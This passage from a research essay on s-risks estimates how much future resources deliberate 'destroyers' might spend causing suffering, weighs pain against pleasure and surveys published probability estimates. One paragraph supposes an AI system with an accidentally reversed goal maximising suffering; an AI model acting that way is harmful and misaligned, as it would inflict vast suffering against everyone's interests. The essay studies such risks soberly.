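People usually use this reasoning to argue for optimism. Selfish wants seem to run out faster than altruistic ones, so people who become millions of times richer might spend most of their wealth on others. Forethought agrees that spending will shift to the wants that run out most slowly, but points out that these may not be altruistic. Someone might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to himself. An unlimited wish for others to suffer could come to dominate a person's spending in the same way.

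So far, billionaires have given away little of what their wealth could earn. Forethought estimates that they hold about $16 trillion in total, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. If great wealth has led to so little altruistic spending, it may lead to equally little spending on cruelty. But a billionaire is very poor compared with someone who owns a galaxy, so these figures are weak evidence of how much such an owner would spend on either.

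### How the motives differ

A sadist who enjoys watching others suffer has limited waking hours, and he can fill some of them with recordings. Hitler, for example, could watch the film of his enemies' deaths repeatedly without killing anyone new. As such a sadist grows wealthier, the share of resources he spends on causing suffering falls towards zero, unless he can multiply his enjoyment. One way would be to copy himself. Forethought imagines people who would want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. A sadist who copied himself without limit, and gave each copy its own victims, would keep the share constant.

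Punishing a fixed group would also take only a small share of a large civilisation's resources. One star could support an estimated 10^25 minds, so tormenting all 8 billion people now alive would take less than a thousand-trillionth of its capacity, if their minds ran on computers. Doing it forever would not raise the share, because the prison would use the same resources each year while the civilisation grew or levelled off. After a million years, the victims would have endured 8 × 10^15 years of agony, over a thousand times the combined length of all human lives so far, even if those lives averaged 50 years. An s-risk could therefore occur even if the share of resources devoted to causing suffering were very close to zero, at least under the definitions that compare future suffering with past suffering.

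If destroyers want to punish a fixed share of the population, the number of victims grows as the population does. Someone who thinks 1% of people deserve endless pain, as many survey participants did, would condemn 10^23 of the 10^25 minds around a single star. The share of resources could be much smaller than the share of people. If a free person uses 100 times as much as a prisoner, a regime that torments 1% of its population uses about 0.01% of its resources on them.

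Some religious texts imply a much higher proportion than 1%. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites two sayings in a major Sunni collection in which people bound for hell outnumber those bound for paradise by 100 to 1, or even 1,000 to 1. A regime would have to badly misread these texts to take them as a target for the share of people it should imprison.

People whose hatred has no limit could devote the largest share of resources to causing suffering. Althaus and colleagues think that most people settle for what is good enough, and that most egoists would be happy with a galaxy or two. They fear that fanatics would want to rearrange every atom to fit their ideology, and that no punishment would ever be severe enough to satisfy them. But people with unlimited hatred wouldn't always put unlimited resources into causing suffering. Those who want to eliminate a group, as the Nazis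 did, need no more resources for that aim once they have killed everyone in it. A fanatic may also have an equally unlimited wish to fill space with fellow believers, which would compete for the same resources.

The average share of resources spent on suffering depends heavily on the rare types. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of destroyers have wants that run out and so spend a negligible share, 9% spend a constant 1%, and 1% have nearly unlimited wants and spend 90%. If all destroyers hold equal resources, the average share is about 1%, and the last group accounts for about nine-tenths of it. That group also has more reason to keep expanding than someone who only wants to punish a fixed group of people. If its members end up with more resources than other destroyers, they should count for more in the average.

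### New victims and copies of old ones

Destroyers with advanced technology could also create victims. Whether they would want to depends on what they value, because sadism, as Buhler defines it in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, can depend on context. A man may want every murderer to suffer without wanting more murderers, in which case a world without murder would satisfy him completely. Someone who prefers a world where guilty people are punished to one where everyone is innocent has a reason to create more guilty people. The share of his resources he devotes to causing suffering could then stay constant or rise, even if he began with very few victims.

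A punisher might also decide that a copy of a murderer's mind is as guilty as the original. If he thinks the crime deserves a fixed total of suffering, he can divide that total among the copies and use about the same amount of resources as before. He would use more only if he thinks each copy deserves the full punishment and that inflicting it is good. Suppose he controls 100,000 units of resources and uses 1 unit to punish a thousand people, a share of 0.001%. Punishing a thousand copies of each person would raise the share to 1%, and punishing 50,000 copies of each would raise it to 50%.

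Movements can find new victims without any technology, by widening their definition of guilt. Althaus and colleagues describe "purity spirals", in which members compete to prove their commitment through increasingly extreme measures, as in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. If a spiral continued, there would always be someone left to punish, so a desire to punish that looked limited would grow with the population. The movement might also come to see suffering as purifying and impose it on its own members. Althaus and colleagues call these possibilities far-fetched, and both historical spirals ended within about a decade. A regime that used AI to lock in its doctrine might prevent further spirals, but it could also lock in a doctrine that always requires new enemies.

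### What past regimes can tell us

Military budgets are easier to find than the cost of camps and torture, but they are a poor substitute for estimates of spending on causing suffering. North Korea's heavy military spending helps the regime stay in power and deter its enemies. It shows that rulers will let their people go hungry to pay for a priority, but not that they would do so to make anyone suffer.

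Camps would probably cost much less. If a state of 26 million people held 100,000 in camps, and spent as much on each prisoner as on an average citizen, the camps would take about 0.4% of its spending. Forced labour might recover some or all of that. Ordinary prisons could cost a similar share. A democracy that imprisoned one person in 200, and spent the average income on each, would use 0.5% of its national income. Only part of this would count towards the share devoted to causing suffering, because voters also want prisons to keep dangerous people away from everyone else, and pleasant prisons would do that just as well.

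How regimes treated their prisoners is better evidence of what they wanted. Althaus and colleagues point to systematic torture in the Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag, Mao's labour camps and the Khmer Rouge prison Tuol Sleng. Its intensity and extent often seemed to exceed what deterrence, interrogation or social control required. This excess matters for the long-term future because a ruler whose machines have made rebellion impossible no longer needs terror, so he will keep using resources to cause suffering only if he wants it for some other reason.

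Some regimes also pursued their hatreds even when this harmed their other aims. The Nazis lost scientists they badly needed. This loss would not appear in any budget for persecution, but it may have been much larger than the direct spending. It doesn't follow that the Nazis would have knowingly accepted the loss, since they also held false beliefs about the value of what they were losing.

Estimates based on past regimes could overstate the future share. Those regimes had living opponents to frighten, and many had a limited set of enemies. If such a regime became a million times richer but had the same enemies and spent the same amount on making them suffer, the share of its resources spent this way would be a million times smaller.

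The figures could also be too low. Poor regimes had to feed their soldiers before they could pay for anything else, and they could torment only people who already existed. Extreme cruelty was also cheap. Burning someone alive took little more than a stake and some firewood, and the victim soon died, which ended the expense. A regime that spent 0.4% on its camps could therefore resemble any of the three in the table, and we could not tell which from its accounts.

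### Rivals, sole rulers and cheap computation

In a divided world, destroyers must spend some of their resources keeping up with rivals. Suppose their resources grow by 2% a year and their rivals' by 3%, because the destroyers spend on causing suffering what their rivals invest. After 500 years, the ratio of the destroyers' resources to their rivals' will be less than 1% of what it was at the start. This loss reduces their control share, so subtracting it from the devoted share as well would count it twice.

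Competition favors destroyers who delay spending on suffering. Forethought expects people who care about the distant future to save more and so outgrow people who prefer to consume now, whether or not their values are good. Patient destroyers might spend almost nothing on suffering while they expand and a great deal afterwards. Because most of their resources would come late, the share devoted to suffering over the whole period could still be high. But the advantage of patience may not have time to take effect if people divide up the available resources early and the division lasts.

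Some fanatics plan far ahead. Mao took decades to consolidate his power, though he and Hitler could be very impatient. If their cause requires suffering, fanatics also devote a larger share of their resources to causing it, because true believers spend less on comfort. A single ruler of everything would not need an army to defend against foreign powers, so he could spend those resources on whatever he liked.

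Cheaper computation would make suffering less expensive to cause, but it would raise the share of resources spent on suffering only for some of those who want it. If the price of tormenting a digital mind halves, a ruler who wants ten thousand victims will spend half as much. For the ruler with two linear wants, who got 0.99 from each unit of resources spent on suffering and 1 from each unit spent on monuments, the same change doubles what he gets from suffering and raises its share from zero to 100%, unless monuments become cheaper too. Low prices could also lead people with a weak wish to make others suffer to act on it, when they might never do so if it were expensive.

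### Paying destroyers to stop

People who care about the victims could offer destroyers something else in exchange for causing less suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that two sides with different values can generally expect to gain more from compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight, unless their values are complete opposites. No deal could benefit both a destroyer who wanted only suffering and an opponent who wanted only to prevent it, but most destroyers probably want other things as well.

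Suppose a destroyer gets a value of 1 from each unit of resources he spends on suffering and a smaller value, v, from each unit he spends on anything else. If he has R units, spending them all on suffering gives him R. If he accepts P more units in exchange for causing no suffering, he gets v × (R + P). He will agree only if P is at least R × (1/v − 1). The table shows the smallest P that a destroyer who controls 1% of all resources would accept.

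| Value to him of a unit spent on other things (v) | Payment, as a multiple of his resources | Payment, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 99% |
| 0 | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

An altruist who considers a unit of resources spent on suffering k times as bad as a unit spent on happiness is good would give up to k units to prevent one from being spent on suffering. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that suffering should get roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. If a unit of resources can produce equal amounts of either, altruists with a k of 4 would be willing to compensate any destroyer whose v is above 0.2 for not causing suffering. With a k of 10, the threshold is about 0.09. The altruists also need enough resources to do this, and many people who are not destroyers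 may not care enough to contribute.

This model assumes that the destroyer always has a use for more resources. If his other wants run out, it becomes harder to pay him not to cause suffering. Suppose punishing his enemies is worth as much to him as tripling his wealth. A ruler with 1% of all resources would give up the punishment for another 2%, but nobody could triple the wealth of a ruler who already had half of everything. Limited wants keep the share of resources he devotes to causing suffering small, but they can also make it impossible to pay him to give up the cruelty that remains.

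Limited wants should at least make such rulers less eager to conquer their neighbours. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how abundance could reduce conflict, considers two powers that each hold half of all resources and value every doubling of their wealth equally. If the total grows by half, a power that ends up with 90% of it gains about two and a half times as much satisfaction as one that keeps its 50%. If the total grows a thousandfold, ending up with 90% adds only about 9% to the gain in satisfaction, so there is little reason to go to war. But the essay makes an exception for people who value having power over other people, as many destroyers would.

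Fanatics might reject any deal. Althaus and colleagues warn that offering people a trade for something they hold sacred can easily backfire, because they see compromise as betrayal. Offering deals also gives everyone else a reason to pretend to want to cause suffering, or to threaten it. And a destroyer who accepts a deal gains a larger control share, so the deal protects people only while he can't take the resources and break his promise. Forethought expects very advanced AI to make contracts much easier to enforce, which would help prevent such broken promises.

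### Whether trade would also help those who want the bad

A small group with good values could benefit from trade. Forethought illustrates this with a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has only a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he might still acquire most of the coins because few other people want them as much. In the same way, a minority that cares about digital minds could pay the owners of those minds to treat them better.

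A sadist could also make the owners an offer. Owners who were indifferent to the minds' welfare would sell to the highest bidder, so their indifference would help a group that wanted misery as much as one that wanted happiness. The kinder group has an advantage if it is richer, or if the owners dislike cruelty even slightly and would therefore charge more for misery. Neither advantage is certain, particularly if the owners don't believe the minds can suffer.

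People who want to cause suffering could also gain resources by trading for ones that others don't want. Forethought imagines that most people want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a minority of utilitarians want to fill as much of the universe as possible with happiness. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the utilitarians got every other galaxy, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. A minority that wanted as much suffering as possible could try to make the same bargain with people who care only about what happens nearby.

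Forethought's rough guess is that altruists are ten times as common among people with roughly linear wants as among people in general. If the same were true of destroyers with unlimited wants, and they were one in 10,000 people overall, they would be one in 1,000 of those competing for distant galaxies. Trade could therefore increase the share of resources controlled by the destroyers who would devote the largest fraction of their resources to causing suffering.

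This bargain is less stable with destroyers than with utilitarians. People who want a quiet life in the Milky Way may not mind if distant galaxies are full of happy strangers, but anyone who cares about suffering will mind if those galaxies are full of victims, however far away they are. Forethought worries that a majority could ban things that a minority values highly. That would be a loss if the minority had good values, but the same power would protect against destroyers.

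Forethought also expects few gains from trade between groups whose wants are linear and require very different uses of resources, unless one use can satisfy both, such as a society that is both blissful and wise. Altruists and destroyers with unlimited wants are unlikely to find such a use, because what makes a mind valuable to one group makes it worthless or worse to the other. Their deals would have to rely on payments, a ban or a division of territory.

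All of these protections require someone other than the destroyer to have power. Suppose one in 1,000 powerful people is a destroyer. If 1,000 people share power equally, the other 999 can outbid him, pay him to stop or ban what he wants to do. If one of the 1,000 takes everything, the chance that it is the destroyer is 0.1%. The expected share of resources under a destroyer's control is 0.1% in both cases, but a destroyer who controls everything can spend as much as he likes on suffering, because nobody else has anything to offer him.

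## How close the result would come to the worst possible

A destroyer who controlled everything and used all of it to cause suffering could still fall far short of the worst possible outcome if he used it inefficiently. The severity fraction measures how close he comes to that outcome. No data exist on it, but what we know about motives suggests it would usually be small. Its value also depends on how one measures suffering and on ethics.

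### Why most destroyers would fall short

A punisher wants particular people to suffer, and usually wants them to understand why. His victims must remember what they did and connect the pain with it, so he can't replace them with whatever kind of mind suffers most per unit of energy. If he believes in degrees of guilt, he will also give most of them less than the worst punishment. A cruel ruler wants to see the suffering himself or have others see it, so unseen suffering does nothing for him, however little energy it takes. He also needs victims whose reactions he can recognise. Neither man is trying to get the most suffering out of each unit of energy, and if they get all they want, they have no reason to look for a more efficient way.

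Several modest shortfalls can combine into a large one. Suppose half of the devoted resources go to guards and buildings, each victim's mind uses ten times as much energy as the most efficient mind that could suffer equally, and the average victim suffers a fifth as intensely as possible. The severity fraction is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%.

The true figure could be much lower. Forethought argues that the value of different uses of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which the best uses are far better than nearly all the others. In one survey it cites, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Forethought makes the argument about good futures, but it also thinks the very worst experiences are far worse than most others. If bad uses of resources follow the same pattern, a destroyer who isn't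 aiming for the maximum would probably reach only a tiny fraction of it. The survey is weak evidence for this because it asked people to compare two memories, not uses of resources.

Some agents would come much closer to the worst possible result. An AI system with an accidentally reversed goal would try to cause as much suffering as it could. An agent carrying out a threat against an opponent who cared about total suffering would have had a reason to threaten as much suffering as possible for the resources used. These agents may be rare, but if the typical severity fraction is one in a million, a single agent at 50% would cause as much suffering as half a million typical ones, each with the same resources.

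### Whether the worst pain exceeds the greatest pleasure

The severity fraction compares one amount of suffering with another, so it doesn't depend on how pain compares with pleasure. That comparison matters when weighing the suffering against any good in the rest of the future. MacAskill concedes that the worst future would be much worse than the best would be good. He bases this on human experience, in which the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures.

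A fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, whereas mating gives it only a chance of one pregnancy. Evolution may therefore have made the pain that keeps an animal away from death stronger than any pleasure that draws it towards a mate.

Carl Shulman concludes in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) that this imbalance need not apply to designed minds. He imagines computing hardware built to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he calls hedonium, and a counterpart for pain, dolorium. By default, he expects dolorium to produce as many units of pain per joule as hedonium produces units of pleasure. If intense feeling requires memory, reflection and links to decision-making, pleasure and pain should require them equally. Evolution limited both feelings because they had to guide an animal's behaviour, but a designer could set either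 to its maximum.

If Shulman is right, a utilitarian who gives pleasure and pain equal weight would judge the future good on balance even if it contained only somewhat more hedonium than dolorium. He thinks even quite weak benevolence might produce that surplus.

Commenting on Shulman's post, the writer Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states should be easier to produce than pleasant ones. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to damage because this was useful, and that designers need not copy the link. Shulman's reply seems right for minds cut off from their surroundings. But Gwern pointed out that a mind with accurate information and preferences about the world can be satisfied only if the world really is arranged to suit it, which takes more work. Anyone who thinks happiness is worth little unless it is based on the truth should therefore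 expect good lives to take more resources to create than hedonium.

Another commenter suggested that hedonium and dolorium would tend to appear in the same futures. If powerful factions want to fill space with pleasure, their rivals can extort resources by threatening to produce pain. There may be little of either in a future where nobody powerful cares about pleasure or pain. Shulman replied by asking whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

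The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) points out that H = D leaves out how hard the hardware is to develop, and dolorium might be easier to build even if it ran no more efficiently. He also separates efficiency from intensity, since the most pain per joule might come from a vast number of mild pains rather than a few extreme ones. In that case, a destroyer who wanted agony would cause less suffering per joule than the maximum possible, even with perfect technology.

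Magnus Vinding, who argues for giving priority to reducing suffering, replies to Shulman in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He objects that Shulman assumes the symmetry without defending it. On some views, going back to Epicurus, the greatest pleasure is the absence of all disturbance, so extreme pain has no counterpart. Vinding adds that if very intense suffering helped animals compete in the past, it might also help designed minds in a competitive future. That would make D larger than H only in practice, because Shulman compares what hardware could do, not what competition would favour. But it is a reason to expect more pain than the symmetry implies.

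Tomasik accepts much of Shulman's argument but rejects the conclusion that great happiness can make up for great suffering. On the website Reducing Suffering, he compares the components of happiness and suffering and finds that many in one have an opposite in the other. For example, a brain can judge a situation good instead of bad, and learn to repeat an action instead of avoiding it. Hormones and other bodily changes correspond less closely. He thinks it plausible that some possible mind could feel pleasure as intense as the pain of torture.

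He then imagines a button that would create one tortured person and two blissful ones, with the torture about as intense as the bliss. He would not press it, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree. He thinks nothing compensates for a moment of agony, because a person in it would give up all future happiness to make it stop. He suggests that happiness can outweigh suffering only if the sufferer would agree, at every moment, to continue for the sake of a later reward.

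Tomasik admits this argument can be reversed. Someone in extreme bliss might accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it, and one could let that person's judgement decide instead. He sides with the sufferer because this fits his moral intuitions, which he says very likely come from the same evolved bias that Shulman describes. He doesn't think their origin discredits them or that there is a right answer.

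Shulman and Tomasik could therefore agree on everything about energy and minds and still disagree about the value of the future. If w is the moral weight of a unit of suffering relative to a unit of happiness, and value is proportional to resources, then the worst future is k times as bad as the best is good, where

k = (D ÷ H) × w

If H = D and pain and pleasure have equal weight, k is 1. If the same resources can produce a hundred times as much pain as pleasure, and pain counts ten times as much, k is 1,000. In Tomasik's view, no finite w is high enough when the suffering is unbearable.

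### Whether suffering comes in amounts

All these calculations need a unit of pleasure and a unit of pain. Knutsson compares Shulman's question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. Nobody can answer that without first deciding what counts as one unit of each.

In an earlier essay, Knutsson (2016) writes that to add up happiness and suffering, we would have to be able to say, for example, that Ann suffers twice as much as Ben is happy, and to add such figures across people as we add lengths. The figures could be rough, but they would have to approximate real quantities. Knutsson doubts that such quantities exist, and reports that most economists also reject this kind of measurement.

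One of his reasons is that happiness and suffering may be too different to share a scale, just as it makes little sense to say that someone has close friendships five times as much as he is being deceived. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension of experience. This dispute matters a great deal for k, but the severity fraction would make sense either way because it doesn't involve happiness. One pain could be twice as bad as another even if no pleasure could be twice as good as a pain is bad.

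Knutsson's doubts go further. He doesn't believe that suffering, taken by itself, has the structure needed to add it up across individuals, and the severity fraction can't be calculated without such sums.

The best rival account Knutsson finds, from the economist Francis Edgeworth and the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, measures pleasure and displeasure by counting steps, each roughly the smallest difference someone can perceive. Knutsson objects that if Adam perceives twice as many steps as Bob, he may only be better at telling his feelings apart. The objection is especially serious for a worst possible future, which on this account would contain minds designed to notice extremely fine differences. Such a mind would have a high count, but Knutsson thinks it might not be suffering especially severely. Brain scans can't settle the matter, because someone must first decide which brain processes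 count as twice as much suffering as others.

Severity also depends on the zero point, the level of reward that counts as neutral. Tomasik describes a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose it receives 0.3. If 0.5 is neutral, the program is 0.2 below neutral out of a possible 0.5, so its severity is 40%. If 1 is neutral, it is 0.7 below neutral out of a possible 1, so its severity is 70%. The program's behaviour doesn't show which neutral point is correct.

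If Knutsson is right that we can at most rank pains by severity, we could still say that one person's pain is worse than another's, but percentages would be meaningless. For example, if we label three levels of pain 1, 2 and 10, a future with everyone at the middle level is 20% as bad as one with everyone at the top. If we label them 1, 9 and 10, the ranking is the same, but the first future is 90% as bad.

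The control share and the devoted share would be unaffected, because we can measure energy and matter. We could still estimate the fraction of all resources that destroyers use to cause suffering, and the number of victims. But we could not convert these figures into a factual estimate of the suffering as a fraction of the worst possible.

Knutsson sees two ways of continuing without such facts. One is to imagine whole futures as fully as possible and judge which is worse, without adding anything up. The other, which he attributes to Tomasik, is to make up numbers that express one's own values and calculate with them. An advantage of calculating is that the result may surprise whoever chose the numbers and make them reconsider the numbers or their overall judgement.

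A more disciplined way to choose numbers is to compare futures with gambles. Forethought uses this method to measure how good a future is, and it works for bad futures too. Suppose someone thinks that getting a particular future for sure is exactly as bad as a 1% chance of the worst possible future and a 99% chance of a future with no suffering. For that person, it is 1% as bad as the worst. The method needs no unit of pain, but it does need consistent answers about gambles. The 1% describes the person's moral view, so someone else who knew all the same facts could say 50%.

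### How ethics sets the yardstick

Even if we could measure every pain exactly, we would need an ethical view to say how bad many pains are together. The following scenario shows how much depends on that view. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life, or 10^60 years of human life if minds can run on computers.

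Suppose a regime permanently controls 1% of all resources and spends 1% of that share on punishing biological humans, who each use as many resources as anyone else. Together they endure 10^30 years of suffering. One year in every thousand is unbearable, as bad as anything a mind can feel, and the others are a tenth as intense. In the table, the regime always succeeds, and only the view used to judge the result changes.

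| View | Worst possible outcome | This regime, as a fraction of it |
|---|---|---|
| All suffering adds up, and only biological minds count | 10^34 years of the worst pain | 10^−5 |
| Only unbearable suffering counts, and only in biological minds | 10^34 years of the worst pain | 10^−7 |
| All suffering adds up, and digital minds count | 10^60 years of the worst pain | 10^−31 |
| An outcome is as bad as its worst moment | One moment of the worst pain | 100% |

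In the first three rows, the regime spends the same one ten-thousandth of all resources on suffering, so the rows differ only in the severity fraction, which is 10% in the first, 0.1% in the second and 10^−27 in the third. No digital mind suffers in this scenario, so counting such minds lowers the fraction only because the worst possible outcome becomes far worse. If a regime punished only digital minds, counting them would instead raise the fraction, because the regime's badness would be zero if they were ignored.

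The second row is a lexical view, meaning that no amount of mild pain can be as bad as some extreme pain. Mild pain can still break ties, but an ordinary fraction can't show this. The usual objection is to imagine making an unbearable pain very slightly milder but giving it to many more people, which seems worse. Repeating this step eventually leads to mild discomfort for an enormous number of people, which should be worse than the original agony. A defender of the lexical view has to say that at least one step doesn't make things worse, which implies a sharp break between two nearly identical pains.

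The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that we already accept a break of this kind. A very slightly bad state differs only slightly from a neutral one, yet no number of neutral states adds up to something as bad. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding 2020) adds that the break need not occur at a precise level of an outside stimulus, such as the temperature of a hot object. Tomasik places it at the point where the sufferer would no longer agree to go on. I find the comparison with neutral states only partly convincing, because going from neutral to bad is a change of kind, while going from very bad to slightly worse looks like a change of degree.

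Rejecting lexical views also has a drawback: it means accepting that enough lives that are barely not worth living would be worse than any given number of lives of torment. In *The weight of suffering*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2024) assumes that this is false. He also assumes that enough lives not worth living can make any addition of good lives bad overall. Together with some structural principles, these premises imply that no amount of well-being can make up for suffering of a certain depth. Someone who accepts his argument therefore has reason to use the second row and to treat k as unlimited.

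Serious arguments support the last row of the table, though many people will find it absurd. The forum essay *Is effective altruism fundamentally flawed* takes up a problem that the philosopher John Taurek raised in 1977. If Amy and Susie both suffer, neither feels more than Bob would if he suffered alone. Taurek was asking whom to help, but if suffering in different people never adds up, a future can't be worse than the worst thing anyone in it feels. Knutsson also reports a version of utilitarianism that uses only rankings of experiences and tries to improve the worst-off moment in the world. On either view, control shares and devoted shares hardly matter, and a single victim in the worst possible pain is enough to reach the maximum.

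A less extreme possibility is that badness increases with suffering but cannot exceed a ceiling. If badness reached half of its ceiling at 10^20 years of the worst pain, this regime, which causes the equivalent of 10^29 such years, would come within a billionth of the ceiling. More destroyers, or more powerful ones, would add almost no badness. Forethought notes that the result depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it limits the badness of the whole universe, which may be vastly larger than the part humanity can reach, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total, and the badness it adds grows almost in proportion to the suffering it causes. The first and third rows would then be nearly right.

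People who are unsure which view is correct can't simply average the fractions. Suppose someone gives digital minds a 10% chance of counting. The average of the first and third rows, weighted by these chances, is about 10^−5. But if this person first calculates the expected size of the worst possible outcome, they get about 10^59 years of the worst pain, nearly all of it from the 10% chance of the larger figure. Dividing the regime's suffering by that gives 10^−30. The two answers differ by a factor of about 10^25, even though both calculations use the same victims and the same uncertainty.

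## Published estimates and how the way of asking changes them

Few people who write about s-risks have put a probability on them, and the published figures don't isolate deliberate suffering. When a reader asked Lukas Gloor, co-author of the 2017 paper on s-risks, whether anyone had given even rough probabilities for different ways the future could go badly, he replied, "Not in any principled way, no." He thought the numbers would rarely change anyone's mind, because someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would act on a very small probability, while someone who cares as much about creating happiness would need a large one. Baumann has likewise guessed that people disagree about s-risks more because of their moral views than their views on likelihood.

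### Rankings against extinction

The best-known numerical comparison with extinction comes from an online discussion in 2017. One participant argued that a future of vast suffering (an "s-risk") could be over a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely, so everyone should work on preventing it. Someone the participant thanked as "Paul", almost certainly the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replied with a guess that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction-type risks, and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On those figures, s-risks would have to be 1,000 times worse than extinction to deserve the same priority.

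Christiano gave no time period for his guess and no separate figure for deliberate harm. But he wrote that, of the known causes under discussion, only conflict seemed to him a sensible route to "optimized suffering". His guess may therefore be mostly about threats, which are deliberate, though he doesn't say so explicitly.

Turning his ratio into a probability requires an estimate of extinction risk. If the ratio held for this century, MacAskill's estimate of a 1% existential risk would put s-risks at 0.01%, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 17% would put them at 0.17%. Existential risks include both the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and any permanent, drastic loss of its potential. A permanent cruel regime would count, so both estimates may already include some of the s-risks that the ratio is meant to compare with them.

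80,000 Hours' *S-risks*, an introduction to the field, gives a similar ranking in words. It guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction have a "very low" likelihood, "much lower than risks of human extinction", but adds that this is hard to know because so few people study s-risks. It also says the future could contain vastly more suffering than Earth's past, especially if many more individuals are alive. Such a future could count as an s-risk even if most of those individuals were happy, so the same organisation might give a much higher estimate if asked about s-risks in this broader sense.

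Sotala and Gloor use the broader definition and claim that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. They also define two narrower outcomes. In a "net suffering" outcome, at some point more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. In a "pan-generational" net suffering outcome, the same is true of everyone who will ever live. The pan-generational outcome is closest to what 80,000 Hours calls worse than extinction, at least for someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight.

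All three judgements could therefore be correct, since they would conflict only if "s-risk" meant the same thing in each. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a mostly happy future that contains an astronomical amount of suffering, and a 0.1% chance of a future worse than extinction. Then s-risks in the broad sense are about as likely as extinction, as Sotala and Gloor claim. Futures worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, as 80,000 Hours guesses, and the ratio of extinction to such futures is 100 to 1, as Christiano estimates.

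The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that s-risks are too likely to ignore, although nobody can calculate their precise probability. It argues this partly because vast suffering could come about in many independent ways, all of which would have to be avoided. More ways raise the total probability, but only in proportion to their number. Ten ways with a one-in-a-million chance each add up to about one in 100,000, which some people would still consider negligible. The argument also covers factory farming on a cosmic scale and suffering inside useful computer programs, so it could hold even if deliberate harm were extremely unlikely.

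In their essay on fanaticism, Althaus and colleagues claim that deliberate harm plausibly accounts for most expected future suffering. This claim is about deliberate harm's share of the total, so it could be true whatever the size of the total. It could also be true if deliberate harm is rare. If deliberate s-risks were 100 times less likely than incidental ones but caused 1,000 times as much suffering when they happened, they would account for about 91% of the suffering expected from the two types. But "plausibly" could mean a 20% or an 80% chance that the claim is true.

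### Guesses about suffering in space

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) thinks settling space is more likely to increase suffering than to decrease it, even if human values guide the settlers. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, a long list of his probabilities for uncertain questions, he gives a 72% chance that human-inspired space colonisation, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it prevents. He gives numbers because he considers them an efficient way to tell others what he believes, but he warns that most of those on the list are quick intuitive guesses.

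Tomasik originally asked whether colonisation would "cause net suffering". When Pablo Stafforini answered in his own list, *My beliefs*, he noticed that the question could mean two things. He put the chance that the future would contain more suffering than happiness at 1%, because he expected the agents who shape the future to strongly prefer happiness and to have driven most other sentient life extinct. He put the chance that there would be more suffering than before colonisation at 99%. Tomasik had meant only the change in suffering, and later reworded the question.

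Stafforini's two answers differ by a factor of 99, although he held both at the same time about the same future. His later list, *My beliefs, updated*, uses the original wording and puts the chance at 10%. That is ten times his first answer, if he still took the question to be about the balance of happiness and suffering.

Tomasik and Stafforini disagree widely on a second question from the two lists. Tomasik gives a 52% chance that artificial general intelligence under human control would lead to less expected suffering than an uncontrolled one, while Stafforini's updated figure is 5%. Stafforini's version of the question adds the condition that he judge by the beliefs he would hold after another ten years of thought, but this seems unlikely to explain much of the gap. He thinks uncontrolled AI would probably result in no suffering, presumably because nothing sentient would be left, whereas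 people in control would fill space with beings who could suffer. Neither figure measures how much of that suffering would be intentional.

Other writers estimate the overall balance of the future. Gloor guessed, very roughly, that the future has about 100 times as much room for creating extreme happiness as for preventing extreme suffering, and warned that such numbers need a lot of caution. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that preventing human extinction is good in expectation, mainly because our descendants will tend to have values that present people would endorse on reflection, and the technology to act on them. Their conclusion is only about whether the value of the future is positive, so it is compatible with many different probabilities of deliberate harm.

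### Aird's database

The largest collection of related estimates is a spreadsheet that Michael Aird started in 2020 while working with Convergence Analysis, a research group. It covers extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation and similar outcomes. In May 2020 it listed dozens of estimates for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, but had no entry for s-risks. Aird was still updating it in May 2023.

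In a report in the database, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) estimated a 0.00013% chance that an asteroid would end civilisation or human life within 100 years. They also discussed bad global governance, the kind of danger closest to lasting tyranny, but thought nobody could quantify the chance that it would lead to an outcome that severe.

A later version of the database includes an estimate that does concern lasting tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He also gave figures for particular circumstances:

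| Condition | Chance of a lasting world totalitarian government |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

The first and third figures together imply that Caplan saw at most a 20% chance of the world uniting under one government, since 20% of 25% is already 5%. A question that assumed such a government would have produced an answer five times as high as the general question, and 250 times as high as a question that assumed the number of countries would not fall.

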